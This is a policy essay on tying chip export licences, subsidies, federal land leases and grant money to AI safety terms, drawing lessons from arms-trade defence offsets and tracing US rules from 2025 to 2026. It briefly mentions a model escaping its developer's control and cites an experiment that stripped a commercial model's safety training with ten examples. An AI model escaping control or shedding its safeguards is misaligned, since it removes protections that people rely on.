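# Tying chip access, subsidies and tariff relief to AI safety: lessons from defence offsets

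## What conditional access and defence offsets are

Governments control several things that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) want, and that other states want for their own industries: advanced chips, public money, lower tariffs and entry to large markets. A government can supply these on ordinary commercial terms or ask for something in return. Some proposals would have it ask for safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious incidents afterwards.

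Conditional access is a benefit, such as chip access, a subsidy or tariff relief, that a government gives only while the recipient keeps stated commitments. The government is the grantor, and the firm or state that owes the commitments is the obligor. For example, a chip-exporting state might license a shipment of processors to a data-centre operator abroad, on condition that the operator tests every large model it trains before anyone can use it. This is a safety condition, a term about the development, testing, deployment or reporting of AI that is meant to prevent harm from the system. A term requiring the operator to keep the chips away from barred users would be a security condition, which the operator could meet in full without testing any models.

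Conditional access binds only those who accept the benefit, whereas a general law binds everyone within its reach, including firms that want nothing from the government. A condition therefore misses any developer who can do without the chips or the money. But general laws usually have little force abroad, while a condition can reach a foreign company or government that no domestic statute covers. A voluntary pledge also depends on consent, but a firm that breaks one may lose nothing except reputation.

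Sanctions are harder to distinguish from conditional access. A sanction takes away ordinary trade or finance to punish or change conduct, and its target never agreed to the terms, whereas an obligor knows the terms in advance and accepts them. The distinction still depends on the baseline used for comparison. A state that bans a product for everybody and then offers exemptions in exchange for promises has arguably both imposed a sanction and offered conditional access.

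A grantor holds an obligor to its commitments through leverage, which is whatever the obligor would still lose if the grantor withdrew the benefit now. Chips already in the obligor's possession provide little leverage unless the grantor can switch them off or cut off their support. A grantor can keep some leverage by splitting the benefit into tranches, which are instalments released one at a time after a check.

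Arms importers have made this kind of bargain for decades. A defence offset is investment, work or technology that an arms seller must provide to the buying country as a condition of the sale. The buying government is the grantor, the arms contract is the benefit, and the seller is the obligor. *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025) traces the modern practice to the 1970s and counts around 80 countries with official offset legislation. Many of them avoid the word "offset". Finland uses the term "industrial participation", and Peru has a directorate for "industrial and social compensation".

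### One offset from contract to discharge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, also collects data on defence offsets. *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016), one of its annual reports to Congress, gives a hypothetical example. Nation A buys ten fighter jets from an American firm, Company B, for $500 million. The contract includes a 100 per cent offset, so Company B owes Nation A $500 million of offset activity in addition to the jets.

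Governments set by policy both the contract value above which they ask for offsets and the percentage they ask for. Hobbs cites past thresholds as low as $1 million in Brazil and as high as $305 million in India. Above the threshold, most governments ask for offsets worth between 30 and 100 per cent of the contract, according to *Blissfully Blind* (Goodman 2024), a study for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. The offset agreement normally also sets the forms of compensation, the duration and any penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting definitions (2011). Those definitions also cover "best effort" agreements, in which the seller promises only to try to meet the obligation.

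Next comes the choice of projects. In the invented sale, Nation A's government decides what it wants and how much each item will count:

| Project | Type | Actual value | Offset credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know-how to repair and maintain the jets | Direct | $30 million | $180 million |
| Jet components from factories in Nation A | Direct | $240 million | $240 million |
| Marble statues for resale | Indirect | $45 million | $45 million |
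| Submarine technology | Indirect | $35 million | $35 million |
| Total | | $350 million | $500 million |

A direct offset relates to the equipment being sold, as the maintenance know-how does. An indirect offset is unrelated to that equipment and can take almost any form. Hobbs, for example, mentions a shrimp farm as part of a radar deal.

Company B then does the work and submits a claim for each activity. Nation A awards offset credit, which is the amount it counts towards the obligation. Credit can exceed what the seller spent because a buyer may apply a multiplier to activities it particularly wants. Here, a multiplier of six accounts for the whole difference between the $350 million spent and the $500 million credited. Once the credits reach $500 million, Nation A formally accepts that Company B has met its obligation, a step known as discharge. If the credits fall short at the deadline,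 any penalty clause in the agreement applies.

A seller can discharge its obligation without making Nation A better off than it would have been without the condition. Company B, for example, might have bought components from the same factories anyway because they were cheap. Additionality is the share of a claimed result that would not have happened without the condition, and no step from claim to discharge requires anyone to measure it.

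### The size of the market, and what the figures cover

Between 1993 and 2015, 55 American firms reported 1,050 offset agreements to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The firms took on obligations of $110.9 billion against contracts worth $180.7 billion, or about 61 per cent. The yearly figure varied widely, from 34 per cent in 1993 to 125 per cent in 2003 and 39 per cent in 2015. These percentages cover only contracts that carried an offset. For the arms trade as a whole, Hobbs gives estimates of 30 to 40 per cent of total value.

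Over the same years, American firms carried out 14,700 transactions, with an actual value of $75.6 billion, to meet their obligations. Indirect offsets made up 59 per cent of that value and direct offsets 40 per cent. The largest category was purchases of off-the-shelf goods from the buying country, at 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for subcontracting and 18 per cent for technology transfer.

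More recent figures are sparser and harder to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* series had reached its twenty-eighth report by May 2024, the latest on the agency's list. Goodman cites the twenty-seventh for a figure of only $1.41 billion in new agreements for 2021, but separately estimates $26.1 billion to $34.5 billion for fiscal year 2021 in one US arms sales programme alone. BIS attributed the low figure partly to the pandemic, while Goodman suspects that companies are not reporting all their agreements. Some of the gap must also come from Goodman's method, which multiplies each country's usual offset percentage by the value of proposed sales, because those sales can shrink or fall through before anyone signs. Neither figure seems a reliable measure of the American market. For the worldwide total, Goodman cites a projection by the consultancy Avascent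 of $371 billion in offsets for 2021 to 2025.

The BIS data are good evidence of how much sellers promise and claim, but weak evidence of what buyers gain. The data come from the sellers. Current rules, restated in a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), require US firms to report agreements above $5 million and transactions for which they have claimed credit of $250,000 or more. BIS publishes totals and keeps each firm's data confidential unless the firm agrees to disclosure. Congress asked for the reports to learn how offsets affect American industry, so the published figures record the value and type of each activity, not whether a factory in the buying country stayed open.

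### Who pays, and why buyers ask anyway

In practice the buyer pays for an offset, because the seller adds its cost to the price of the weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a company that sells military aircraft and agrees to train plant managers in the buying country, and remarks that this "distorts the true price of the aircraft". In sales that the US government manages, the charge is open. Hobbs describes how the Department of Defense bills the foreign buyer for the offset costs and reimburses the American firm. In direct commercial sales the cost can be much harder to find. Goodman quotes a former head of the United Arab Emirates' offset programme, who complained that sellers hide it in the contract and that some charge offset fees even to countries that never asked for offsets.

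Hobbs, drawing on several economists, reports that a government could often buy the weapons and the side projects separately for less than the package costs.

Buyers still ask for offsets, partly for strategic reasons. A country that can repair its own jets depends less on the seller's goodwill in a war, and some technologies are sold only as part of a large arms deal. Goodman finds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed several European governments back towards offsets for this sort of reason. Domestic politics also matters, because an expensive foreign weapon is easier to defend in parliament when it brings jobs. Hobbs notes that offsets let politicians subsidise local firms when an open subsidy might be unpopular, which suggests that part of their appeal is that the cost is hard to see.

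The United States officially disapproves of offsets. President George H. W. Bush issued a policy on them in 1990, and Congress put most of it into statute in 1992. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the policy treats offsets as "economically inefficient and trade distorting" and bars federal agencies from encouraging them or committing American firms to them. Firms may still agree to offsets, and several have told BIS that they usually could not make the sale otherwise. The president may also approve exceptions, though Hobbs found that BIS reports published since 2008 omit this provision.

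"Inefficient" refers to the extra cost and to the way an offset steers work to a supplier based on its location rather than its price or quality. "Trade distorting" refers to the effects on other firms. BIS describes American prime contractors who took on foreign subcontractors to meet a short-term offset requirement and then kept them, at the expense of domestic suppliers. Technology transfer can also create a competitor, and Hobbs gives the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer as an example of a company that gained expertise this way. The United States is not a neutral judge, since its firms usually owe the offsets and, as Hobbs points out, its own Buy American rules have much in common with them, but the evidence that buyers overpay does not depend on the American view.

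### Where the comparison breaks down

An arms buyer imposes terms on a seller, whereas a chip-exporting state imposes them on a buyer, so their leverage comes from different sources. Arms buyers gain leverage when sellers compete. In the late 1980s two American fighter manufacturers were bidding against each other in South Korea, and according to Hobbs, South Korean officials used the competition to raise their offset demand from 30 to 60 per cent of the contract. The US Defense Security Assistance Agency then told both companies that it would not support an offer above 30 per cent, which removed most of the advantage South Korea had gained from the competition. A chip exporter has leverage when buyers compete for scarce chips and no other country sells comparable ones. A second supplier with easier terms would weaken the exporter's safety conditions by giving buyers roughly the leverage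 that a second bidder gave South Korea.

An arms seller can recover the cost of an offset by raising its price, but a chip buyer must either absorb the cost of compliance or bargain for a discount. The exporting state also usually licenses a sale by a private chip company rather than selling the chips itself. The company loses revenue when the conditions deter a customer, so it has an incentive to argue for weaker ones. These differences apply mainly to chips. With subsidies, the grantor spends its own money, as an arms buyer does, and a government buying AI services for its own use is in almost the same position as Nation A.

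The second difficulty is that much of the benefit of a safety condition goes to countries other than the grantor. An offset brings the grantor benefits at home, such as a factory, a maintenance depot or jobs in a minister's district, and local people will notice and complain if the seller fails to deliver. When a safety condition leads a foreign developer to catch a dangerous flaw before release, the benefit spreads across every country where people would have used the model, including countries that gave up nothing to secure it, while the grantor alone bears the loss from any sale it refuses. Grantors are therefore likely to ask for less safety than is worth having, and to give up safety terms first when the obligor offers local investment instead. They should be less willing to give up security conditions, because they can regard keeping chips from a rival as their own gain.

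The local gains from offsets can also invite political interference, a problem that safety conditions may partly avoid. Goodman recounts how the offices of Poland's president and prime minister intervened in the F-16 fighter negotiations to promote favoured offset projects and to secure some for their own political districts. A requirement to test a model offers fewer opportunities for this, although a minister could still steer the testing contract to a friend.

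Safety is also harder to measure than offset spending, which is counted in dollars. Nation A may be generous in counting $30 million of know-how as $180 million, but the parties can still add that figure to the value of the statues and see how far Company B is from $500 million. Safety has no agreed unit, so there is no similar way to add a week of testing by outside experts to a promise to report incidents. Completing nine of ten agreed tests does not provide 90 per cent of the safety if the tenth would have found the problem. A grantor could require the obligor to spend a fixed sum on safety work, and progress could again be counted in dollars. But this would measure spending rather than safety, and a developer could meet much of the target by relabelling research it was already doing.

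## Choosing the lever: access to AI chips

Several of the most detailed proposals for conditional access start with advanced AI chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, and those companies are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these governments act together, a buyer they refuse has no comparable supplier.

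Chips also go out of date quickly. If a developer bought ten years' supply and then ignored the grantor's terms, rivals with newer processors would overtake it. The grantor can therefore still withhold later chips after the first delivery, whereas an arms importer often has nothing left to withhold once it has paid for its jets. The controls also need to cover very little of the chip trade, since Belfield puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

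This leverage depends on AI progress continuing to come largely from more computing power, an assumption Belfield states. If developers could get the same results from better algorithms, or by spreading a training run across many small sites, losing access to chips would set them back less.

### How an export licence carries terms

The legal instrument is the export licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence for a chip based on its performance, destination, buyer and intended use. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review, and can attach conditions to an approval. It can also create a licence exception, which lets exporters skip the application if the sale meets listed conditions.

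American export controls still apply to a chip after it is sold. Moving it to a third country is a "reexport" and handing it to someone else in the same country is an "in-country transfer", and either can require a new licence. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so it matters little that most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

The exporter usually holds the licence, but the buyer would carry out the safety practices, so a testing condition would have to be imposed by contract. Nvidia, for example, might need a data-centre operator to sign an undertaking to have large models tested, and might have to stop deliveries if the operator broke it. BIS would have direct power over the exporter, but could influence the operator only through the exporter or by controlling later shipments.

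### What the proposals would trade

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the chip-producing countries would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that comply with safeguards set by a new International AI Agency. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

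The importing state would be the obligor, but it would meet its commitment by regulating the developers on its territory. Belfield sketches what such regulation could grow to include:

- notice to the government before a very large training run, and later a full risk assessment
- protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft
- usage reports and audits for the largest data centres
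- independent tests before release, with power for the regulator to refuse it

The risk assessment and the release tests are safety conditions. Protecting the weights is a security condition. The usage reports could be either, since they would show both secret training runs and missing chips.

A country that fell out of compliance would stop receiving new chips until it complied again. To make this possible, Belfield proposes that governments first give each chip a unique identity and track it in a registry, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The plan would then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, followed by security features in the chips themselves. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the safety regime only in the fourth and last phase.

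That order makes political sense, because each of the first three phases helps to stop smuggling and so brings its own security benefit. But governments could get what they wanted from those phases and never reach the fourth. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model inspection agreement. Many generations of chips and AI models would pass in that time. Cutting off a whole country would also hurt its careful developers, not just the careless one, so members might hesitate to do it for anything short of a flagrant breach.

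Belfield argues that chip-producing countries would join to protect themselves, even if much of the benefit of safer AI goes to other countries. An unsafe system trained abroad could harm them, and a "compute haven" with lax rules would undercut their own regulated companies. Protecting those companies seems the more dependable motive, because they would lobby for it.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, in the collection *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, attaches the condition to the chip instead of the country. It starts from a licence exception for small orders, which let a firm in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 processors a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. The exception set no limit for the country as a whole. A smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, so Burga expected the exception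 to become the weakest link in the controls.

Burga would have BIS cut the allowance to 200 chips in countries suspected of diversion, and let firms there import up to the old limit if the extra chips carried a new "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip company would have to show either that it and BIS could regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a barred country, or that the chip would lose much of its usefulness for barred activities. Either safeguard would have to resist tampering. BIS would certify each chip model once, and could revoke the certificate if someone found a way around the safeguard. Chip companies would bear the burden of proof, partly because BIS lacks the staff to do the testing alone.

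Under this scheme, the chip company gets a larger market in return for better chip design, and no AI developer would have to do anything differently. The scheme comes closest to addressing safety when it suggests that chips might slow down during unauthorised training of models with military uses. Even that would govern who trains a model, not how carefully they do it.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud companies now sell storage that meets the standard. This is decent evidence that companies will build to a published specification when market access depends on it. It is weaker evidence of additionality, since cloud companies had commercial reasons to offer strong encryption anyway. Chipmakers may not have similar reasons to add on-chip features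 that mainly help a government supervise their customers.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a similar bargain, in which chips with built-in governance features would be easier to license. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) ties the idea more closely to safety. Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, pushes their use out of sight unless there is a supervised alternative. Gomes proposes wide access combined with safeguards in the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable logs of training runs, a process called attestation, and would limit the computing power available to any workload that lacked attestation. An international body with some of the functions of the nuclear agency would oversee the system.

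In principle, such a chip could enforce a safety condition directly by blocking a large training job until someone had filed the required assessment. But the chip could confirm only that an assessment existed, so people would still have to judge its quality. Gomes accepts that hardware is not enough without institutions, software safeguards and legal liability.

### What Washington has asked for

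The US government has experimented with chip conditions more than any other, and has often changed its policy. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The first controls, in 2022, had covered China and a few other states under arms embargoes. Burga counts only 18 countries that faced no restrictions under the 2025 rule.

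The Diffusion Rule was openly a bargain. According to a summary for exporters, *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, buyers and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" would get access to the best American models and to the large clusters of chips needed to train them. One mitigation required data-centre operators seeking advance approval for a particular country to be able to verify that their chips had not left it. Despite the word "safety", the concrete terms dealt with where chips and weights went.

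Exporters would have had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that its promise not to enforce the rule did not cover chips for companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries, because that licence requirement predated the rule. An operator that had spent money on location checks early in 2025, expecting easier access in return, would have learned to wait before making a similar investment again.

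The Trump administration's next moves were commercial. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to assemble complete packages of chips, models and services for foreign buyers and offers government help with financing. Each package must include cybersecurity measures. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences.

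The H20 deal suggests that governments may not hold firm on security. Earlier in the year the administration had considered the chip sensitive enough to require a licence. It then in effect accepted whatever risk justified that requirement in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which does nothing to reduce the risk. If a government will give up a security condition on those terms, it is unlikely to demand more for giving up a safety condition, whose benefits it has to share with the rest of the world.

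In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed with rules for more powerful chips, in the class of Nvidia's H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the change as a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions, and notes that the United States raised tariffs in parallel on chips with the same performance thresholds. The Federal Register text shows how detailed licence conditions can be. An exporter must supply American customers first and must not divert factory capacity from them. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the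 chips remotely.

A draft rule of March 2026 would have set stricter conditions for larger orders. For the largest, the buyer would have needed assurances from its government and would have had to match the purchase with investment in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft. The investment condition was a defence offset in reverse, because the selling country would have required the buyer to invest in the seller's industry. That is hard to reconcile with the long-standing American view that offsets distort trade. Scaling conditions by order size still has merit, because it spares small customers and focuses on the few able to train a very large model. Arms importers similarly ask for offsets only above a certain contract value.

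### The rule of November 2026

The current regime began on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. In line with a recent executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". BIS published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

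The new rule mainly targets rented computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, since 2009, BIS had not considered providing computing capacity through the cloud to be an export. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The rule closes much of this gap by controlling the hardware. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That group has more than 20 members, including China.

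"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones working as a whole. At the rate Burga uses, the threshold equals roughly 760 H100 processors, worth about $19 million. This is well below the scale used to train frontier models. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these processors would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a tenth of what Belfield gives for training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

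If a data centre starts to serve such customers after delivery, its owner or operator must get a licence. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. The restriction does not apply to the kind of commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the timing to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Chinese company reported to have made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may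 have ended up in China. Other provisions tighten the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on designers from restricted countries.

Governments can face consequences too, not only companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. This warning is the closest the current regime comes to Belfield's idea of holding a state responsible for what happens on its territory, although it concerns smuggling and resale.

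Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster names two parts that remain, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The small-order exception that Burga wanted to amend therefore appears to be gone. Burga's idea could still be applied, because BIS could offer easier licences for certified chips in the five newly restricted countries, four of which Burga listed as likely diversion routes.

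### How many of the terms concern safety

The table sorts the main terms of these six measures by purpose.

| Measure | Security | Money | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide chip licences; licences for model weights; yearly cap on small orders; location verification | None | None |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Cybersecurity measures in each package | None | None |
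| H20 deal, August 2025 | None | 15 per cent of revenue | None |
| China licence policy, January 2026 | Cap on shipments; bar on prohibited users and uses; screening of remote users | American customers first; no diversion of factory capacity; parallel tariff | None |
| Draft rule, March 2026 (withdrawn) | Assurances from the buyer's government | Matching investment in American AI | None |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving embargoed-country firms; licences for five more countries; customer due diligence; reports on exempt sales; tighter checks by chip factories | None | None |

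Of these 19 terms, 14 concern security, five concern money and none concerns safety. Dividing the clauses differently would change the total, and the terms that protect American supply could count as security. The classification of the government assurances in the March draft is the least certain, because a government can give assurances about either smuggling or testing. A developer could satisfy every other term by keeping its chips in the right country, turning away barred customers and paying what it owed, even if it released a dangerous model without testing it.

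The danger of AI is nevertheless part of the official case for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule on the grounds that hostile states could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber-attacks, and its remedy is to keep computing power from those states. That reasoning does not cover a developer in a friendly country whose model helps a terrorist build a weapon or escapes the developer's control.

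Adding a safety term would require relatively few new legal tools, because BIS already decides case by case, sets a computing threshold and makes exporters look into what a data centre does for its customers. It could approve a large shipment to Malaysia on condition that anyone using the chips for a training run above a stated size first commissions an outside test. Administering that condition would be harder. Burga describes BIS as chronically short of money and staff even for its existing work, and judging whether a model test was adequate requires different expertise from tracing a shipment.

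### Whether conditions drive buyers away

The usual objection to chip controls is that customers will find other suppliers. Burga accepts much of this, arguing that broad restrictions hurt American companies immediately and, over time, encourage buyers to design American parts out of their products and foreign competitors to fill the gap. The November rule gives manufacturers that want to sell their servers freely more reason to avoid American chips altogether. Under ordinary export law, a foreign product with only a small share of American content can fall outside American control, but Morrison Foerster points out that reexporters cannot rely on this allowance when they know of a prohibited data-centre use.

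Burga replies that conditions would solve this problem, because secure chips could be sold in places where a blanket ban would stop every chip. That works if buyers accept the security features. A foreign government may well dislike a processor that reports its location or slows down on instructions from abroad, and prefer a somewhat worse one without those features. Burga does not estimate how many sales the certificate would save or lose.

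Belfield argues instead that buyers have no alternative suppliers. The supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies in it still earn high margins despite attempts to compete with them. This was a reasonable judgement in 2024 and is probably still right about the very best chips. But a buyer can switch to a less capable chip that meets its needs, and many data centres mostly run models that others have trained.

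For the same reason, safety conditions might deter fewer customers than security conditions do. A testing requirement that applied only to very large training runs would cost most buyers nothing, while a location check or a licence application affects every chip in the shipment. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier developer already spends. The few companies that train at that scale would be the most likely to object, and they also most need the best chips.

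Some critics doubt that withholding chips achieves much, even where there is no rival supplier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost, despite severe limits on the hardware it could buy. Gomes concludes that controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from appearing. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments found little diversion, but by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

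These cases are better evidence against a total ban than against conditional access. A ban fails if the target builds a strong model anyway, but a condition can still work if the developer would do better with more chips and can get them more cheaply by complying than by smuggling. DeepSeek's success does suggest that the chips were worth less to it than American officials had assumed, which would reduce the leverage they provide. Some of Gomes's other evidence for displacement is only loosely relevant. For example, a survey found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited chatbots, but this has little to do with what happens when a state cannot import processors.

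Belfield also replies to the objection that a Secure Chips Agreement would antagonise China. When Belfield wrote, the controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, so an agreement would at least have offered renewed access in return for verified assurances. Since January 2026, China has been able to get H200-class chips through case-by-case licences that require no safety practices. The United States could still ask for safety practices in exchange for better chips, but it has already given away part of what it had to offer.

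Even better enforcement would not stop some dangerous changes to a model, because they need almost no computing power and chip conditions reach only the few organisations that need a great deal of it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. Attested chips would not prevent this on the millions of ordinary computers that already exist, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the scheme. Access to chips is therefore a plausible lever for influencing what developers do before and during a large training run, but a poor one for influencing what other people do with the model once its weights are public.

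## Choosing the lever: subsidies, tariff relief and market entry

Conditions on chip access work on developers that still need more chips. A developer that has enough hardware, or has already trained its model, may care more about other things that governments control, such as land and money for data centres, lower tariffs or permission to sell to millions of customers. An official choosing among these benefits needs to know who holds each one, whom it reaches, how fast the holder can withdraw it, and when the recipient will have received so much of it that losing the rest would do it little harm.

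### Federal land with safety terms

On 14 January 2025, a day after announcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration attached a safety condition to another benefit, leases of federal land. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each on their land. Companies would compete to lease the sites for data centres able to train models at or near the state of the art. Each bidder had to describe its planned training work and how it would secure the site.

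The order listed ten sets of terms for the leases. One required tenants to meet government standards for protecting everything on the site, including model weights. Another required them to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, run or stored at the site, so that the institute could assess national-security and other significant risks.

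This was a safety condition, but a weak one. The order did not specify the tests, a passing standard or what a developer had to do after a bad result, and it gave the institute no power to stop a release. It also covered only models connected with the site, so a company could have trained its riskiest model elsewhere.

The order offered tenants a large site and a route through federal permitting, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027, but no cash. Tenants would pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews and new power lines. They would also have to supply new clean power matched hour by hour to their use, and either buy a share of their most advanced chips from American factories or plan how to qualify such chips for use. The chip term resembles an offset because it steers work to local industry. A company deciding whether to bid would have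 weighed all these demands together, and cooperation on testing was probably among the cheapest to meet.

A lease on federal land gives the government more leverage once the tenant has built a data centre there, because the tenant cannot take the building away. A cash grant, by contrast, provides no leverage once the recipient has the money. The government might still hesitate to evict a tenant whose models it used, and the order required tenants to offer their models for national-security work.

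President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for announcing the winning bids. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also offers federal land and adds financial support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify on size alone, with $500 million in committed capital spending or more than 100 megawatts of added electricity demand. The new order does not require a developer to test a model or protect its weights.

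Within about six months, Washington had increased the benefit and dropped the safety condition. A president can create a condition quickly by executive order, but the next president can remove it just as quickly. Terms in a statute or a signed lease would have been harder to undo.

Subsidies of this kind reach only companies that want to build in the grantor's territory. They also most influence firms that are short of capital, which are not usually the ones training the most powerful models. The largest developers may value fast permits and land with a power supply more than a grant.

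### Federal money against state AI laws

The Trump administration has used the same lever to discourage AI regulation. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), directed the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider limiting their discretionary grants to states that either did not pass a conflicting law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce one while they received the grant.

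The grant condition is drafted more clearly than the testing term in the Biden order. It specifies who is bound, what conduct it covers and for how long, and an official could easily check whether a state had enforced a law. But it rewards states for regulating less. The Secretary's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, so a law requiring companies to publish safety reports could have been listed.

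Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband fund, known as BEAD, in 2021 to connect homes and businesses without fast internet. Changes in June 2025 left an estimated $21 billion unallocated. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, argues that the statute does not let the administration use this money to influence AI policy. Congress divided the fund among the states by formula. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the fund, can reject a state's spending plan that is not in the public interest or does not fit the permitted uses, but those uses all concern connectivity.

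The administration seems to reason that AI increases demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI make those networks less valuable. McGrail replies that the same reasoning would let the agency withhold broadband money over a state's cryptocurrency rules. Even if the statute were ambiguous, courts expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, or attaches conditions to money for states.

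McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with an interest in the outcome, but concedes that states would probably lose if they argued that the condition coerces them. West Virginia's share of the money at stake equals about 2.8 per cent of its annual budget, whereas the Supreme Court has struck down a threat to more than 10 per cent of a state's budget. McGrail also concedes that states might struggle to get a court to hear the statutory argument, because the law limits most challenges to cases of corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

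The statutory argument would apply equally to a condition that favours safety. A future administration could not easily use BEAD to reward states that require model testing, because the statute mentions neither model testing nor deregulation. A government that wants safety terms on public money should put them in the law that provides the money.

Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the condition failed, because some states may have passed milder laws than they otherwise would have.

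States also had little reason to comply by giving up a law, because no state could yet plan to spend the money it might gain. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported at the end of June that the head of NTIA had promised guidance on about $20 billion "this summer". In early September the agency redirected some of the money to places that still lacked service and, as *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported, put off further guidance on other uses. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month.

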